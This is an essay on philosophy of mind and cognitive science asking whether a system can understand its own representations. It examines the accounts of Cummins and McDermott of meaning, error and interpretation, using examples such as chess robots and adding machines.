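# Can a System Understand Its Own Representations? Self-Models and the Limits of Introspection

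## What understanding one's own representations could mean

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an inner state or structure that stands for something and that a system uses because it stands for that thing. Cognitive scientists explain seeing, planning and reasoning by how these states arise and affect one another. Philosophers have long asked how a state of a brain or a computer can be about anything. Less attention has gone to whether the brain or computer also understands its own representations, and whether it has to understand them for them to mean anything. People seem to have this understanding. Someone who thinks of a pawn appears to know, without any research, that the thought is about a pawn. It is much less clear what this knowledge consists of, or what would count as the same knowledge in a machine.

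A representation has a vehicle, the physical or computational item that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. On a map, the vehicles are printed lines and the content is the layout of the terrain. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Certain physical states of the machine serve as numerals, and an interpretation, which assigns things, properties and states of affairs to a system's symbols, pairs those numerals with numbers. When the machine is put into the states that stand for 2 and 3, its wiring drives it into the state that stands for 5, and this causal process takes place entirely among the vehicles. The same terms apply to artificial neural networks. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, a forum post on AI interpretability, includes dog heads, curves and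 fur among the contents in an image classifier and treats features of the network as candidate vehicles.

A representation with content can be wrong. It has what Egan calls a satisfaction condition, the condition under which it is accurate, and the world may not meet that condition. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but cannot misrepresent it. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything close to meaning.

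### Four abilities

Suppose a chess robot has a camera, an arm and an inner symbol, S, that is active when a pawn is in view. Its programmers may have labelled S "PAWN" in the code, but the label is for their own convenience, and the robot would play no differently if they had called it "X17". Does the robot understand S? Aaron Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, thought that suitable programs do give computers an understanding of their symbols, and that to go on arguing about whether they *really* understand is to argue about definitions. He was at least right that the word is loose. To say that the robot understands S might be to credit it with any of the following:

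1. It uses S correctly. S becomes active when there is a pawn in view, and this leads to moves that make sense against a pawn.
2. It represents S as a representation. Besides S itself it has a state about what its vision system is reporting, and so it can tell "there is a pawn" from "there seems to be a pawn". Philosophers call such a state a metarepresentation.
3. It knows, or can say, what S stands for.
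4. It knows what makes S stand for that.

A system can use its representations correctly, and even correct mistakes in them, without any metarepresentation. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagines a robot that lowers a straight stick into water. Its vision system reports that the stick has bent. The robot feels the stick, finds it straight and concludes that it never bent. If it remembers its earlier reports, it can add that it first concluded "bent" and then "straight". It still cannot say that the stick *appeared* bent, because it treats its first report only as a conclusion it once reached and has since dropped. To talk about appearances, it would need information about the vision system's output *as* the output of a vision system. McDermott calls this introspective access, in contrast to the normal access through which the same output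 informs the robot about sticks. Similarly, the chess robot might mistake a half-hidden bishop for a pawn, touch it, change its record of the board and play on without any state whose content is "my vision system reports a pawn".

McDermott suspects that some animals are in this position. Archer fish knock insects into the water by shooting droplets at them, and they aim through a surface that bends light. He guesses that evolution built the correction into their visual systems, so that nothing ever looks displaced to them. He offers no experiment on the fish, but the distinction requires only that a creature could perceive the world accurately without having any notion of how the world seems.

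A system can represent S as a representation without knowing what S stands for. Knowing that S stands for pawns takes a state that pairs the symbol with the kind of piece. A robot could think about pawns and flag doubtful reports from its camera, yet lack this pairing. It could even say "there seems to be a pawn", because that sentence mentions pawns but describes how the board looks, and does not pick out S. Similarly, a person who says "that looks red to me" does not pick out a brain state, and could not say which one stands for red.

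A system can also fail to understand its own representations because it doesn't know what they represent. McDermott describes a robot with three kinds of skin sensor, each of which reacts differently to pressure. What a pattern of readings indicates may vary with the environment, and he expects that such a robot would be aware of the readings directly and of their causes only by inference. It could recognize a pattern that had misled it last time without being able to say what the pattern stood for. But the pattern may not stand for anything definite. The chess robot is a clearer example because S does have a definite content. Its log might contain the entry "detector 41 active, unreliable in yellow light", where detector 41 is the part that produces S. If nothing in the robot connects detector 41 with pawns, the robot treats S as something that can be right or wrong without knowing what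 S is about.

As for the last ability on the list, almost nobody has it. A driver can know that a sign means "no entry" and know nothing of the statute that gives it that meaning, and people stand in much the same relation to their own thoughts. According to Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, there is still no widely accepted theory of how mental representations get their meaning. Egan reviews the main candidates, and it is easy to try them on the robot:

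- Information-theoretic accounts hold that S means *pawn* because pawns cause it to become active, given some further conditions. The trouble is that pawn-shaped patterns on the camera's sensor cause it too.
- Teleological accounts appeal to what S has the natural function of indicating. Their defenders have never agreed on whether the state that triggers a frog's tongue has the function of indicating flies, frog food or small dark moving things.
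- Other accounts appeal to structural similarity, the relation between a map and its terrain. Any set of inner states is likely to be similar in structure to a great many things.

Egan herself holds that no natural relation of this kind fixes content by itself, and that the scientist's explanatory purposes also help fix it. If people had to know which of these accounts is true to know what their thoughts were about, hardly anyone would know what they were thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) sets out the general principle, defended by Tyler Burge and John Heil, that a mental state may owe its identity to its relations to other things and a thinker may still recognise the state without identifying those relations.

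The abilities do not strictly build on one another. An engineer could install a file that pairs S with the English word "pawn", and the robot would then correctly answer what S stands for, even if it could not tell how things are from how they seem. Whether printing an entry from a file amounts to *knowing* is debatable. But the example shows that a true statement about a symbol can have very different origins, and much of the later argument about introspection is about which origins count.

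### Words, inner symbols and the feeling of understanding

The choice of examples also causes confusion. In Sloman and McDermott's *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?*, a 1983 panel discussion, McDermott observes that when people think of symbols, they think of words, names, mathematics and road signs. A robot's inner machinery operates on a different kind of symbol.

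Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, explains why the difference matters. For Block, reading the words on a page involves translating them, or at least transcribing them, into the reader's own inner code. He says the words have inherited meaning because they can't be understood without this step, while at least some representations in the brain don't need it and so have autonomous meaning. An English speaker can learn that the Hungarian word *gyalog* means a pawn by pairing it with a concept they already have. A system cannot understand all of its inner symbols this way. If the robot had to translate S into a second inner symbol to understand it, the second symbol would raise the same problem.

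McDermott's example is Edwin Meese, an official in the Reagan administration, thinking about the name "Reagan". Meese thinks about the man using inner structures that refer to the man, and about the name using other structures that refer to the name, because he can know facts about the name too, such as how to pronounce it. His belief that the name refers to the man is a third structure. So Meese can know what "Reagan" refers to and know nothing about the inner structures he uses to know it. A system understands a public word by using inner symbols, and that leaves open whether it understands those symbols in any of the more demanding senses.

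The feeling of understanding is different again. McDermott imagines a castaway who comes home after twenty years and hears everyone blame somebody called Reagan for the country's troubles. At first he has only a name and a description. He picks up more facts, sees Reagan on television, and at some point begins to feel that he knows who Reagan is and can think about him whenever he likes. McDermott considers the sharpness of this feeling an illusion, because the castaway learned about Reagan gradually and there was no well-defined moment at which he became acquainted with him. He compares the feeling to hunger, which seems to mark a sharp difference between an empty stomach and a full one and gets people to look for food. On this account, the feeling of not really knowing who someone is would get people to look for information.

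This is a plausible explanation of what the feeling is for, but McDermott gives no direct evidence for it. The weaker claim, that the feeling and the knowledge don't always occur together, needs hardly any. Many people feel sure they know what "nonplussed" means but use it to mean "unimpressed".

### Introspection, privileged access and self-models

Introspection here means forming beliefs or reports about one's own current mental or internal states by a route other than observing one's own behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* notes that a person can usually tell that she is happy without watching what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three minimal conditions. The process must aim at judgments that are about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about the present or the immediate past. Someone who discovers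 that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. The same is true of a chess robot that watches its own arm reach for a piece and infers that a particular internal state must be active. No major philosopher today holds that introspection reaches everything in the mind, and the early stages of visual processing are a standard example of what it misses.

This definition does not imply that the system is conscious. To avoid implying consciousness, McDermott wrote "cognizant of" rather than "aware of" when he meant only that a robot has access to a representation. His notion of introspective access is also narrower than introspection, since it covers only a flow of information about what some subsystem is doing. A robot could have plenty of this information without forming any belief about what S stands for.

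Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that is not open to an outside observer with the same public evidence. According to the encyclopedia's entry on self-knowledge, philosophers usually mean two things by the phrase: that the resulting knowledge is especially secure, and that only the person who has the states can use the method. These are separate claims, because a method could be exclusive to one person and still be unreliable.

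A self-model is the set of representations a system uses to answer questions about itself, sometimes including questions about how its own perception and reasoning work. The idea goes back at least to Marvin Minsky, who in *Matter, Mind and Models* counted anything as a model of an object for an observer if the observer could use it to answer questions about that object. A man who says how tall he is uses a model of himself in this sense. McDermott's definition emphasizes prediction. His first example is a computer that keeps an office inventory and might list itself there and predict its own replacement in six months. That computer has a self-model but no metarepresentation, because nothing in its inventory concerns what its own symbols stand for.

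### The two questions

The first disagreement is over whether meaning requires anything beyond correct use. In Block's list of tasks for a theory of meaning, explaining why "cat" has meaning and "glurg" does not is separate from explaining how an expression's meaning relates to knowing, learning and using it. An account of what makes S meaningful might therefore never mention whether the robot understands S. Block wants a theory of meaning for psychology to do both tasks, but he does not call a theory defective merely because it omits one. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for shuffling Chinese characters he cannot read, is meant to show that using symbols correctly is not enough. Neither Block's list nor Searle's example settles which other abilities, if any, meaning requires. Requiring the robot to know what S stands for, for example, is a much weaker demand than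 requiring it to know why S stands for that.

The second disagreement is over how much anyone can conclude about a symbol from a system's introspective report of what it stands for. The two issues are largely independent. Someone could hold that S means *pawn* whether or not the robot has any opinion about it, and also that the robot's opinion, when it has one, is a good guide. If Egan is right that content depends partly on what a scientist is trying to explain, introspection looks less promising, since neither the frog nor anyone else could settle whether a state means *fly* or *small dark moving thing* by examining the frog's insides. Even where the content is definite, the report has to come from the right source. When the chess robot reports that S stands for pawns, the report may come from a process that responds to S and to what S does, from the engineer's file, or from a general belief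 that chess robots have symbols for the pieces. The report is true in all three cases, but in the last case the robot would say the same thing if S stood for bishops.

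## Cummins: a theory of meaning must explain understanding

A philosopher who thinks meaning takes more than correct use might require a theory of meaning to explain how a system understands its own representations. Robert Cummins, an American philosopher of psychology, comes close to this, but the requirement he states is about words. The version about inner symbols is a reconstruction from several of his works, though he may have stated it more directly elsewhere.

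*Truth and Meaning* (Cummins, 2002), an essay on Donald Davidson's theory of language, sets out what Cummins calls the communicative constraint. He holds that the meaning of an expression in a natural language is "whatever it is you have to know to understand that expression". A theory of what English words mean therefore has to fit the psychology of the people who speak and hear English. He allows that artificial languages may be an exception, because people may use them mainly to express truths and only secondarily to communicate. An inner code looks like an even clearer exception, since nobody uses it to communicate.

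In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) lists what a theory of mental representation has to do, and the list does not include understanding. He names two constraints as the most fundamental. The explanatory constraint is that the theory should support the explanations cognitive scientists give when they appeal to representations. The implementation constraint is that it should be compatible with the best scientific account of what does the representing in the brain. He adds that the theory does not have to explain everyday statements such as "Peter believes the Normans invaded England in 1066". So anyone who wants to apply the communicative constraint to S, the chess robot's symbol for pawns, needs a separate argument.

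### What it takes to understand a word

Davidson proposed that a theory of truth for a language, of the kind the logician Alfred Tarski invented, could serve as a theory of meaning for it. On this view, to know what "elevator" means is to know what condition a thing must satisfy to count as an elevator. Many philosophers extended the idea to the mind. They reasoned that if understanding a sentence requires a mental state with the same meaning, and the sentence's meaning is a truth condition, then mental representations must have truth conditions too.

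Cummins thinks this gets understanding wrong. If you ask people what "elevator" means, they will describe a little room that moves up and down a shaft in a building, and they may mention the buttons or draw a diagram. Nobody would then doubt that they understood the word. They have shown some basic knowledge of elevators, and in his view that knowledge is the concept. He calls it a theory of elevators, in the loose sense in which a person can have a theory of success.

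His best example is about milking a cow. Suppose the brain contains an arbitrary symbol, |cow|, that refers to cows. Someone who goes to the barn to milk the cow first has to find her, which takes knowledge of how cows look. The symbol contains none of that knowledge. It only indicates that the cow has been recognised. Next the person has to find the udder, and the symbol is again no help unless it calls up stored knowledge about cows. A person who had the symbol without the knowledge could not recognise a cow, reason about one or understand the word "cow".

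So reference and understanding can occur separately, even inside the head. The person in the barn knows about cows and udders, and needs to know nothing about the symbol |cow|. If understanding an inner symbol is just having the knowledge it calls up, then understanding it requires no metarepresentation.

This view of concepts has serious difficulty explaining how people understand phrases they have never met before. Tarski's method explains this with a simple rule that combines |striped| with |fish| to give a symbol that is true of exactly the striped fish. No such rule combines a theory of stripes with a theory of fish, and denying a theory of fish does not produce a theory of everything that isn't a fish. Cummins answers that his opponents have the same problem, because building the symbol |brown shoe| out of its parts does not give anybody a conception of a brown shoe. He hoped that neural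 networks, which store knowledge as know-how in the strengths of their connections, could assemble one body of know-how out of others as needed, but he admitted in 2002 that nobody was close to understanding how.

Truth conditions may also matter more than Cummins allows. Two people who know quite different things about elevators can still disagree about whether a building has one, and the obvious explanation is that they disagree about whether the same truth condition is met. Cummins relies instead on a large overlap in what people know.

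Cummins imagines instructions for building a model village to show that a message and the thought it produces need not share any content. Each instruction is to put an item from a numbered bin on a certain square of a grid. The finished model represents houses, trees and ponds, although the instructions cannot express any of these. Such a system is clearly possible, but English seems less like it than he suggests, because "pond" refers to ponds and a bin number does not. Still, he grants that English might have a truth-conditional semantics. He claims that this would not help to explain how people learn or understand it.

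### The case for applying it to inner symbols

The best argument for extending the constraint starts from why anyone talks about mental representations. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, describes content as an "explanatory loan", an idea he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Cognitive scientists assume that inner states have content and use the assumption to explain what people can do. If nobody can say what content is in a way consistent with their theories, those theories are to that extent ill founded. Understanding is one of the main things people can do, so a theory that gave inner symbols content but made it irrelevant to understanding would fail to support many of the explanations that rely on content.

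The philosopher Stephen Stich also asks why psychologists should mention the meaning of a data structure at all, since its effects in a computer depend on its form, whatever it means. There is a good answer if content helps to explain how the system gets things right, but not if content is only a label that an observer attaches. Egan makes the related point that an interpretation of the adding machine specifies which contents its states have, but we also want to know what those contents contribute to an explanation of the mind.

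Cummins expects a theory of meaning to do more than list correctly which states mean what. In *Interpretational Semantics*, a later part of the 1989 book, he considers the view that a state means *cat* because of its place in a network of inferences. Students usually object that this explains thought by appeal to thought. Their teachers have a technical reply, which is to define all the inferences together in terms of causes and effects. Cummins accepts the reply but still thinks the students have a point, because the view does nothing to explain why having a certain place in a network should amount to having a meaning. One could object in the same way to a theory that correctly paired S with pawns but didn't explain how having S helps the robot deal with pawns.

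These arguments support only the demand that content help to explain competence, which is weaker than the requirement's wording suggests. They give no reason to think that the robot must represent S as a representation or know what S stands for, let alone know *why* S stands for it. Cummins remarks that representation could rest on a resemblance that thinkers themselves cannot see.

A system also cannot understand its inner symbols the way a hearer understands a speaker. *Mental Representation and Meaning*, another chapter of the 1989 book, discusses theories in the philosopher Paul Grice's tradition. On these theories, a speaker means something by having certain intentions towards an audience, and the audience understands by forming beliefs about those intentions. But people do not use their mental representations to communicate. For the theories to apply, parts of the brain would have to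 be agents with their own intentions and beliefs. Cummins sees no reason to believe in such agents, and their beliefs would need explaining in turn.

### Explaining understanding without assuming it

Cummins's 1996 explanatory constraint is meant to prevent this kind of circle. He argues that a definition of representation may not use semantic words such as "means" or "refers", because "representation" is itself a general semantic word. It may not use words for thinking either. His reason is that cognitive scientists explain belief, inference and planning by appeal to representation, so defining representation in terms of rational belief would explain nothing. This reason has little to do with a wish to reduce everything to physics, and he says that his "ontological conscience" is weak.

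Understanding belongs with belief and inference here, so the requirement seems to conflict with the constraint. Whether it really does depends on which of these claims it makes:

- S means *pawn* because the robot understands S as meaning *pawn*.
- An account of what makes S mean *pawn*, which does not itself mention understanding, should help to explain how the robot understands anything.

The first claim is circular. The second is consistent with the explanatory constraint, and nearly follows from it if cognitive scientists use representation to explain understanding. Similarly, an account of transistors should help explain how a computer plays chess, but it would be useless if it described each transistor as playing chess.

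A theory of meaning only has to help explain understanding. To explain how a computer plays chess, one also has to describe its program. To explain understanding, one probably also needs an account of memory and inference, and for some kinds of understanding, an account of self-models. A theory of meaning can leave these to psychologists, as long as it provides something they can use.

### What an adding machine represents

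In 1989 Cummins thought he could explain what representation is by looking at adding machines. Let g be the function that takes each sequence of button presses to the display it causes. The machine adds because there is an interpretation, I, such that

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

Here x is a sequence of presses, y is the display that follows, and the condition holds for every pair of numbers the machine can take. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins compares this arrangement to London's Tower Bridge. Addition is the upper span, the causal process in the machine is the lower span, and the interpretation is the two towers that connect them.

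Cummins holds that the machine represents numbers because it adds, and that no further fact makes its displays stand for numbers. He thinks this is more important than the natural claim that the machine adds because it represents numbers. Suppose the factory put the wrong labels on the keys and crossed the wires in the display. A display that looked like "5" would still mean five to us, but in the machine it might mean something else. To find out what, we would have to look for an interpretation under which the machine adds. What a state means in the system is therefore independent of its label, as with the chess robot's S.

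Intentions don't settle what a data structure represents either. A programmer may describe a data structure in a bridge program as the opponent's hand, but if the program fails completely, the data structure does not represent the hand. Because simulation can be more or less successful, representation comes in degrees. Cummins calls this s-representation ("s" for simulation) and finds it in Galileo's physics too. Galileo wanted to prove that a body accelerating steadily from rest to a speed v travels as far as a body that moves at v/2 for the same time. He drew a triangle and a rectangle of equal area, in which the height stands for the time, the bases for the speeds and the areas for the distances. The areas represent the distances, even though they don't resemble them, because the rules of geometry ensure that the areas correspond to the distances that the laws of motion allow.

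Cummins distinguishes all of this from the contents of thoughts. A calculator represents numbers but has no beliefs, and the data structures a mind uses to parse a sentence are not things the person believes. A person can also know something that none of their inner representations expresses. Cummins imagines directions to his house that include a left turn down the alley with the blue Chevy van in it. Someone who follows them will arrive, and in a sense knows where Cummins lives, without ever representing the house's location.

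The adding machine is a problem for the requirement as it stands. Its states have meanings in the system, but on any ordinary view it understands nothing, so a theory of its representations has no understanding to explain. Cummins expects cognition to come with a different function as the upper span. If that function takes premises to conclusions, a machine that simulates it reasons in the same way that an adding machine adds. Searle would deny that such a machine understands anything, whereas Cummins later titled a chapter of his 1996 book "Why There Is No Symbol Grounding Problem".

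Cummins is more worried that some functions may have no description that is independent of how a particular system computes them, which his explanation needs. Arithmetic provides such a description for addition, and physics provides one for reasoning about falling bodies. There may be none for recognising faces or choosing clothes, because no laws are specific to faces or clothes. People do both, so if he is right to worry, his account of representation leaves out much of what people understand.

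### A chess program that gets a position wrong

In the 1989 account, misrepresenting something and failing to represent it differ only in degree. In 1996, Cummins starts from error. His example is a chess program in an endgame, with a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone king. The program is considering a move with its king. To avoid a stalemate, which would make the game a draw, it looks ahead along a short sequence of moves, M, that would lead to a position P2. The computation requires a representation of P2, but the program builds a representation of a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. It rejects the king move because it concludes that M leads to stalemate, although P2 is not a stalemate.

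Cummins describes the case with four terms:

- The *content* of the representation is P3.
- Its *target* is what the program is using it to represent on this occasion, which is P2, the position after M.
- An *intender* is a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain target. In this case the target is the position after M.
- An *application* is what results when an intender produces a representation. The content of this application is that the position after M is P3.

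The program makes an error because the content of its representation, P3, does not match the target. The error lies in applying the representation to that target, since the same representation would have been correct if M had led to P3. "Intend" is a technical term here, so the program needs no conscious intentions. To show how a mechanism can have a target, Cummins uses an ordinary program variable, CURRENT_POSITION. The rest of the program treats the variable's value as the current position, which is why the programmer chose the name. The function of the mechanism that fills the variable, together with the actual state of the board, determines the target.

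Error in this sense differs from falsehood. Someone who proves a theorem by contradiction has to represent a false supposition, and would make an error by representing a truth instead. Cummins also imagines a student who learns that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same is true of pronounceable nonsense words. The student stores only the first statement. When an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student picks that statement and loses the mark, although it is true.

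The chess program also believes, in Cummins's sense, that the position after M is P3, though none of its representations expresses this belief. It has only an array of pieces and squares, with nothing in it about M. The belief depends on which mechanism produced the array and how other routines will use it. No part of the program reads the array and works out what it is for, so the account doesn't need little people in the brain.

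Cummins considers the phrase "what R represents to the system", where R is any representation, a dangerous way to explain targets. He grants that whatever the program stores in CURRENT_POSITION represents, in a sense, the current position to the program. But saying that the array represents P2 *to the system* and P3 *in fact* suggests a contrast between what it means in the system's own scheme of representation and what it means in ours. Suppose a programmer prints out the array and counts the rows from the wrong end. She will read it as a position that is neither P2 nor P3. Her reading differs from the program's scheme, but this has nothing to do with whether the program has made an error. In the program's own scheme the array means P3, and its target is P2. Both are facts about the program, whether or not the program represents them.

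To have an opinion about its own representations, a system would need a further intender. A robot might have one whose function is to represent what its vision system is currently reporting. This intender would use the kind of information that McDermott's introspective access provides. The robot could then be right or wrong about its own representations, just as the chess program can be right or wrong about the board. This goes well beyond the chess example, but it requires no new kind of meaning. An account that never mentions understanding could therefore help to explain one form of it, the ability to represent S as a representation.

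### Millikan and the problem of too many matches

On the account Cummins recommends in 1996, the array represents P3 because a representation shares its structure with what it represents. Cummins later gives the example of a small neural network for recognising faces, in which the states for female faces lie closer to one another than to the states for male faces. An exact match of structure is called an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that preserves the relations between the parts.

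Such matches are easy to find. The adding machine's states match the numbers, but they also match the Gödel numbers of numerals, which are numerical codes that logicians assign to expressions. They even match a made-up series in which Richard Nixon replaces the number 5. In 1989 Cummins thought it clear that adding machines do not represent Nixon, but he admitted that he had no general account of why not.

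Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains content by biological function, offers a way to choose among the matches. On her view, a bee's dance represents the location of flowers because bees still dance as a result of dances having led other bees to flowers. Similarly, a structure might match many things but would represent only what the system has the function of using it to represent, so isomorphism by itself would be at most half of a theory of content.

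Cummins replies in *Interpretational Semantics* that a representation's function does not narrow down its content. He imagines one trash-collecting robot that "thinks" it is simulating natural processes and another that "thinks" it is simulating a function on numbers with the same structure. Both will pick up trash equally well, so he argues that nothing in their causal or evolutionary history can favour one content over the other. This is not convincing. A biologist who explains why bees still dance has to mention the flowers that fed them, and numbers with the same structure cannot replace flowers in that explanation.

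The distinction between target and content allows a better reply, since function can fix the target while structure fixes the content. The chess program's array may match many things besides a chess position, but the intender fixes the position after M as the target, so the only question is whether the array matches that position. Cummins reads Dretske's attempt to define meaning by function as coming closer to defining the target than the content. If function fixed both, they could never differ, and error would be impossible.

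But part of the objection survives. With enough freedom in how we pair the cells of the array with the squares of the board, the array for P3 will match P2 as well, and the program's error will disappear. Something has to rule out such pairings. Cummins had faced a version of this problem with the adding machine, which anyone could "interpret" as multiplying by ignoring the display and multiplying the inputs on their own. He ruled this out by requiring interpretations to be direct, so that the machine does the computing and the interpretation adds very little. But he could not define directness, and he left it to others to fill the hole or to widen it "enough to sink the ship".

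The obvious candidate is how the rest of the program uses such arrays. The routine that generates moves treats certain cells as neighbouring squares, which rules out any pairing that scatters those neighbours across the board. Use would then help to fix content after all, which concedes something to Millikan. Error would still be possible, because the program's general use of arrays could fix what this array means while the routine that produced it fixed what it was for. Similarly, the chess robot's S would mean *pawn* because of how the robot generally uses it, and the robot could still misapply it to a half-hidden bishop, without needing any view about S in either case.

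## McDermott: the interpretation lies outside the system

Drew McDermott held that symbols can mean things even though nothing inside the system understands them. In his part of Sloman and McDermott's 1983 panel discussion, he distinguished how people assign meanings to symbols from how they *think* they do it, and he expected the answers to differ. Engineers could apparently design a complete vision system with no notion of atomic sensations, although many people believe that seeing starts from them. Similarly, people's conviction that their minds connect a symbol to the thing itself may be a poor guide to how symbols work.

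McDermott models a robot as one or more formal systems with sensors and with effectors that act on the world. A formal system derives new symbol structures from existing ones by applying simple operations, without regard to what the structures mean. The sensors supply the first structures, and the effectors carry out some of the derived structures as instructions. In his example, a car approaches and the sensors put the expression (CAR-COMING) into the system. The system infers (SHOULD-DO (JUMP)) and sends (JUMP) to the effectors, and the robot jumps without any part of it needing to know what a car is.

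The robot still jumps at the right moment, and McDermott's explanation is that its formal system has an interpretation that closely matches the real world. The interpretation has to meet three conditions:

- *Input soundness*: the structures that the sensors produce are usually true under the interpretation. When (CAR-COMING) appears, there usually is a car coming.
- *Inferential soundness*: the system tends to infer true structures from other true structures.
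- *Output soundness*: the effectors tend to perform the actions that the interpretation assigns to the structures they receive, so (JUMP) produces a jump.

The words "usually" and "tends" allow for error. A robot that jumps out of the way of a cardboard car contains a false structure, but the interpretation still holds as long as such errors are rare.

Any interesting formal system has infinitely many interpretations. McDermott mentions one in which (CAR-COMING) means that rice pudding is nearby and (SHOULD-DO (JUMP)) means that his mother is doing a headstand. It fails because the sensors produce (CAR-COMING) in traffic, usually with no rice pudding nearby, and because nearby rice pudding is no reason to conclude that his mother is doing a headstand. He expects every robot to have a "standard sound interpretation" that meets all three conditions in our world. He admits that it probably has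 many variants, but he ignores them as unimportant.

### Why the meanings can't be inside

McDermott concludes that the interpretation of the robot's symbols has to stay outside its head. He argues that adding a component that contains the symbols' meanings would not change this. If the component is another formal system, it consists of more symbols, which need an interpretation as much as the original ones did. If it contains the meanings in some other way, the robot is no longer a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but "some more mystical entity". In his view, the interpretation plays no role in how the robot works and is only a tool for explaining how it works.

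The chess robot's file, in which an engineer paired the symbol S with the English word "pawn", is a component of the first kind. Both entries in the file are symbols, so the file cannot give S its meaning, but it still lets the robot answer a question about S. McDermott is right that the interpretation itself has no functional role, because an interpretation pairs symbols with actual cars and pawns, which are not in the robot. But a *description* of the interpretation can be in the robot and affect what it does. So the dilemma refutes a theory about where meaning comes from but leaves open whether a robot could know what its own symbols stand for.

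Sloman faces a related regress, in which a program understands each notation only by translating it into another. To escape it, he starts with symbols for things inside the machine. A memory address refers to a location because it makes the machine's activities involve that location, and an instruction denotes an action because it makes the machine perform the action. The machine goes to the location without looking up what the address means. Sloman concludes that even simple computers themselves attach primitive meanings to their symbols, regardless of how people interpret them. McDermott would say only that an interpretation exists, but they agree that no part of the machine has to read the symbols.

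An inner reader of this kind is called a homunculus, a little person in the head. If I understand my inner symbols because a homunculus reads them, the homunculus needs its own inner symbols and a smaller homunculus to read those. According to McDermott, theorists who tried to explain the mind by symbols kept running into this problem until computer science showed that a device can manipulate symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. Block also avoids the homunculus, remarking that nobody has to read the representations in the brain the way somebody has to read the words on a page.

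The inner interpreter keeps coming back, and Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, blames the examples that cognitive scientists use. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, once explained the theory that minds manipulate symbols by pointing out that people use books, and use the fish as a symbol for Christianity. But a book needs a reader, so Slezak argues that anyone who models inner symbols on books and pictures has already put an interpreter into the theory. Daniel Dennett had defended such homunculi as a temporary device, harmless if the theorist can replace each one with simpler parts until no intelligence is left to explain. Slezak thinks this one can't be removed that way, because the idea of a symbol that someone has to understand already includes an interpreter.

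McDermott takes this a little far. One of his targets is a description of an interpreter that examines symbols and carries out the actions they specify. Ordinary computers contain circuits that do this without understanding anything. But he is right to reject a reader who has to grasp what the symbols stand for. He says computational symbols are meaningless in that sense, but that this matters no more than the meaninglessness of nerve impulses.

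### From soundness to harmony

As McDermott stated them in 1983, the three conditions allow too many interpretations. Suppose (CAR-COMING) and (SHOULD-DO (JUMP)) both mean "something exists", and (JUMP) means a jump. Then the sensors never produce a false statement, the inference always leads from one true statement to another, and the effectors carry out the action the interpretation assigns to (JUMP). This interpretation meets the three conditions better than the sensible one does, but it is useless for explaining how the robot survives in traffic.

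A more serious rival interpretation takes (CAR-COMING) to mean "car-shaped pattern on the camera". On this reading, when the robot jumps away from a cardboard car, its sensors are correct and the mistake is in its inference, since a car-shaped pattern was no reason to jump on that occasion. Each component still works most of the time, so both interpretations pass. The difference is hard to dismiss as unimportant, because it determines whether the robot misperceived something or reasoned badly.

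McDermott later set a stricter standard for interpretations in *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), which Stenberg examines at length in *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* (2005). He argues that simply assigning an interpretation to a system's symbols establishes only what they *could* mean. They actually mean whatever the most harmonious interpretation assigns to them, where a harmonious interpretation gives a coherent story about how the symbols relate to what the system senses and does. Reading (CAR-COMING) as "something exists" fails because it doesn't explain why the robot jumps. Reading it as a pattern in the camera fails if the robot also has a microphone that can trigger the symbol, since the patterns of light and sound have little in common except that cars produce them.

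McDermott considers it a scientific question which interpretation is the most harmonious. The search for it resembles code-breaking and geology, where there is a right answer before anyone finds it. A code-breaker guesses what a few letters stand for and tries the guess on the rest of the message. Many guesses will fit one word, but very few will turn three pages into sensible text. A geologist may think of several ways a boulder could have reached a field, but only a glacier also explains the scratched bedrock and the shape of the valley.

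The comparisons are a little too favourable to McDermott, though. The code-breaker's coherent story is evidence of a separate fact, which is what somebody wrote in the original message. Similarly, the glacier either was there or wasn't. But on McDermott's view, there is no separate fact about what a symbol means that the most harmonious interpretation could get right or wrong.

On this method, as in Cummins's treatment of the mislabelled adding machine, the people who built a system can be wrong about what it represents. Suppose an engineer names a variable ROOM_TEMPERATURE, but the sensor is pressed against the robot's motor, so the variable tracks the motor's temperature. The robot slows down whenever the value is high, which stops the motor from overheating. Everything the robot does with the variable makes sense if it stands for the motor's temperature, but very little does if it stands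 for the room's. If the robot instead used the value only to advise visitors whether to take off their coats, the better interpretation would be that the variable stands for the room's temperature and is usually wrong. So neither the label nor what the variable tracks is enough on its own to determine what it represents.

Some AI researchers did leave the interpretation to the designer. Nils Nilsson, whom Slezak quotes, took a program's sentences to describe the objects and relations its designer had in mind. Stenberg instead concludes from McDermott's account that only investigation can show what the numbers in a weather simulation refer to. If the simulation fails as badly as Cummins's bridge program, they may refer to nothing. He describes a similar test for nerve cells. Researchers might think that some cells in the retina compute a difference in brightness to help detect an edge. If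 no later process that deals with shapes uses the result, the researchers have probably misunderstood the cells.

Sometimes two interpretations fit equally well. McDermott says that a symbol in a frog's brain could mean "insect present" or "edible object present", and that there is no way to settle which, and no particular reason to, because the two are essentially the same thing in the frog's environment. This seems right for frogs, but it would be odd to say about people, who can think about an insect without thinking about food. People also do different things with the two thoughts, which gives an interpreter of a human brain much more evidence.

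### The wall and the Battle of Waterloo

John Searle thought rival interpretations were far easier to find than this. He wrote that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program", an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any the brain runs. Hilary Putnam argued similarly, offering a proof that any ordinary physical system with enough distinguishable parts, such as a rock, realizes every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states.

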